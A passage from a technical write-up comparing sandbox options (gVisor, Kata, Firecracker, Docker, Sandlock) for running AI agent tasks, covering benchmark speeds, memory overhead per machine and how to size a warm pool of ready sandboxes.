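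Compiling the Linux kernel is a harder test because it combines calculation with many small files and short-lived programs. Moore and Zenla's results imply that it took at least 1.6 times as long in both gVisor and Kata as in Docker. But in a separate test of system calls, Kata and Firecracker created new processes more than twice as fast as Docker. A microVM can therefore be fast at one part of a job and still be slow overall.

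Network services show a different pattern. Once the web server in Segarra and colleagues' test was running, a small request took 0.12 milliseconds in an ordinary process, 0.24 in Firecracker and 0.39 in gVisor. An extra quarter of a millisecond would matter to hardly any tool call, but a database test that sends 100,000 requests one at a time would take about 27 seconds longer in gVisor than in an ordinary process.

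Wang and Zheng tested running speed with the Redis database. Each test sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients, and the results are medians of five tests. Sandlock handled about 75,000 requests a second, the same as Redis without a sandbox, while Docker handled about 76% as many. Docker's slowest 1% of requests also took roughly three times as long.

These tests used Sandlock's default rules, which don't involve its supervisor. Connections go through the supervisor, which is slower, when a rule names a particular server, such as the npm registry. In a separate test of such a rule, with both ends of the connection in sandboxes, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, compared with 19 under Docker. The delay is tiny compared with a request over the internet, but the Redis result doesn't include it.

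Start-up time and running speed can favour different sandboxes. Suppose an operator finds that gVisor starts in 0.7 seconds and slows package installations by 40%, while a microVM starts in 1.9 seconds and slows them by 10%. The two take equally long when the extra start-up time equals the time saved while running:

**break-even work = (1.9 − 0.7) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 4 seconds**

gVisor is faster for anything shorter than that. For an installation with 30 seconds of work, it takes 42.7 seconds and the microVM takes 34.9. If the microVM starts from a snapshot in less than 0.7 seconds, it is faster for installations of any length.

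Published results are a poor substitute for such a measurement, especially for gVisor. Ant Group reported in gVisor (2021) that 70% of its applications in the sandbox had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. However, Ant's engineers had worked to remove the bottlenecks that affected it, and most of its applications were not short shell commands. gVisor's own performance guide is older. When a user asked about its disk tests in the thread *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), a gVisor developer replied that the guide was about six years old and "needs a refresh".

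Junior found that gVisor was five to six times faster than runc at reading and writing small blocks on a disk. The developer said something had to be wrong with that result. gVisor's data may have come from a cache in memory while runc's came from the disk. Caching can easily make a benchmark misleading, and the error is harder to notice when it inflates the result only slightly.

Most benchmarks also run one sandbox on an otherwise idle machine. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured a program's memory performance while up to seven neighbouring sandboxes loaded the machine. gVisor was slower from the beginning, and both gVisor and runc slowed further as more neighbours ran. Firecracker was slow just after it started, while it was getting memory from the host, but after that the neighbours no longer affected it. A microVM that serves one short call may spend most of its time in that slow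 phase, so mainly longer sessions benefit.

### Memory and the number of sandboxes per machine

Memory often limits how many sandboxes fit on a machine, because agents leave the processor idle while they wait for the model. On DeepSeek's platform, about 90% of sandboxes used an average of 5% or less of their requested processor capacity over their lifetime.

Cheng and colleagues found that one of their containers needed about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak. If 512 of them peaked at once, they would use about 100 GB, or 5% of the memory in a machine with 2 TB of RAM. However, these containers ran only basic tools, and a large compilation or a browser would need far more.

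A microVM adds memory for its own kernel, for files the kernel keeps in its cache, and for the VMM on the host. AWS's figure of less than 5 MB covers only the VMM. Suppose the whole addition is 128 MB per sandbox:

| 512 sandboxes | Containers | MicroVMs with 128 MB more each |
|---|---|---|
| All idle | 26 GB | 91 GB |
| All at peak | 102 GB | 168 GB |
| Share of 2 TB at peak | 5.1% | 8.4% |

The fixed amount of memory increases peak use by 64% but makes idle use three and a half times as large, so it matters most for a warm pool, where every sandbox is idle. gVisor's Sentry also adds a fixed amount, which its developers describe as small.

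DeepSeek's experience suggests that the difference can be larger in practice. Each of its machines has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Part of this gap probably comes from the workload, since DeepSeek uses microVMs for demanding jobs such as security tasks and operating a desktop. But according to Huang and colleagues, microVMs also waste memory because the host and guest hold duplicate copies of files and the guest doesn't automatically return memory it no longer needs.

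DeepSeek avoids this duplication by letting all microVMs on a machine read the image files from one copy in the host's memory. In a test, this reduced peak memory use by 40%, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Sharing between customers who don't trust one another may also allow some of the timing attacks that led Firecracker's developers to advise against merging identical memory pages.

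To reclaim unused memory, DeepSeek has each guest drop cached files that no program has read for a while and return the space to the host. This hardly changed peak memory use but cut use over the whole test by 21%. DeepSeek's sandboxes typically live for about 15 minutes. This matters much less for a sandbox that serves a single call, because deleting the sandbox frees all of its memory.

### How large a warm pool has to be

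A warm pool has to supply calls while replacements for the used sandboxes are still starting. On average, the number of replacements in progress is:

**sandboxes being replaced = calls per second × refill time in seconds**

If calls arrive at 5 a second and a microVM takes 2 seconds to start, an average of 10 calls arrive during each start. A pool of 10 would often run empty, because calls don't arrive evenly. If they arrive independently, a pool of about 19 sandboxes would keep the chance of finding it empty below 1%. At 178 MB each, as in the idle row of the table, 19 microVMs need only 3.4 GB.

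The sandboxes in use usually take far more memory than the pool. At 5 calls a second, each running for 30 seconds, 150 sandboxes are busy at any moment and need about 49 GB at their peak. A pool also doesn't reduce the machine's work, because the machine still has to start 5 sandboxes a second, only earlier. If it can't keep up, a pool of any size will eventually run out.

The refill time must include everything that happens before a sandbox is ready. If the host must first download the image and a replacement takes 17.4 seconds, as in Sivaraman and colleagues' test, the average number of replacements in progress rises from 10 to 87. An operator who sized the pool for a 2-second refill would probably notice the mistake just after an image update, when no machine has the new version yet.

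Bursts are harder to plan for because the formula only holds for a steady rate. If 100 agents start work in the same second, a pool of 19 serves the first 19 and the other 81 wait for a cold start. A training job at DeepSeek can request up to 32,000 sandboxes almost at once, and keeping that many ready would tie up several terabytes of memory. The platform handles these bursts mostly by loading images quickly and spreading the new sandboxes over many machines.

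For very short tasks, DeepSeek avoids most of the refill time by reusing existing containers and trying to remove whatever each task left behind. Huang and colleagues call this cleanup "best-effort", so traces of one task may remain when the next one runs. The containers run inside a larger virtual machine, which protects the host but doesn't protect tasks from each other. That may be acceptable when all the tasks belong to one company's training run, but a service with many customers should use a fresh sandbox for each task, even though it takes longer.
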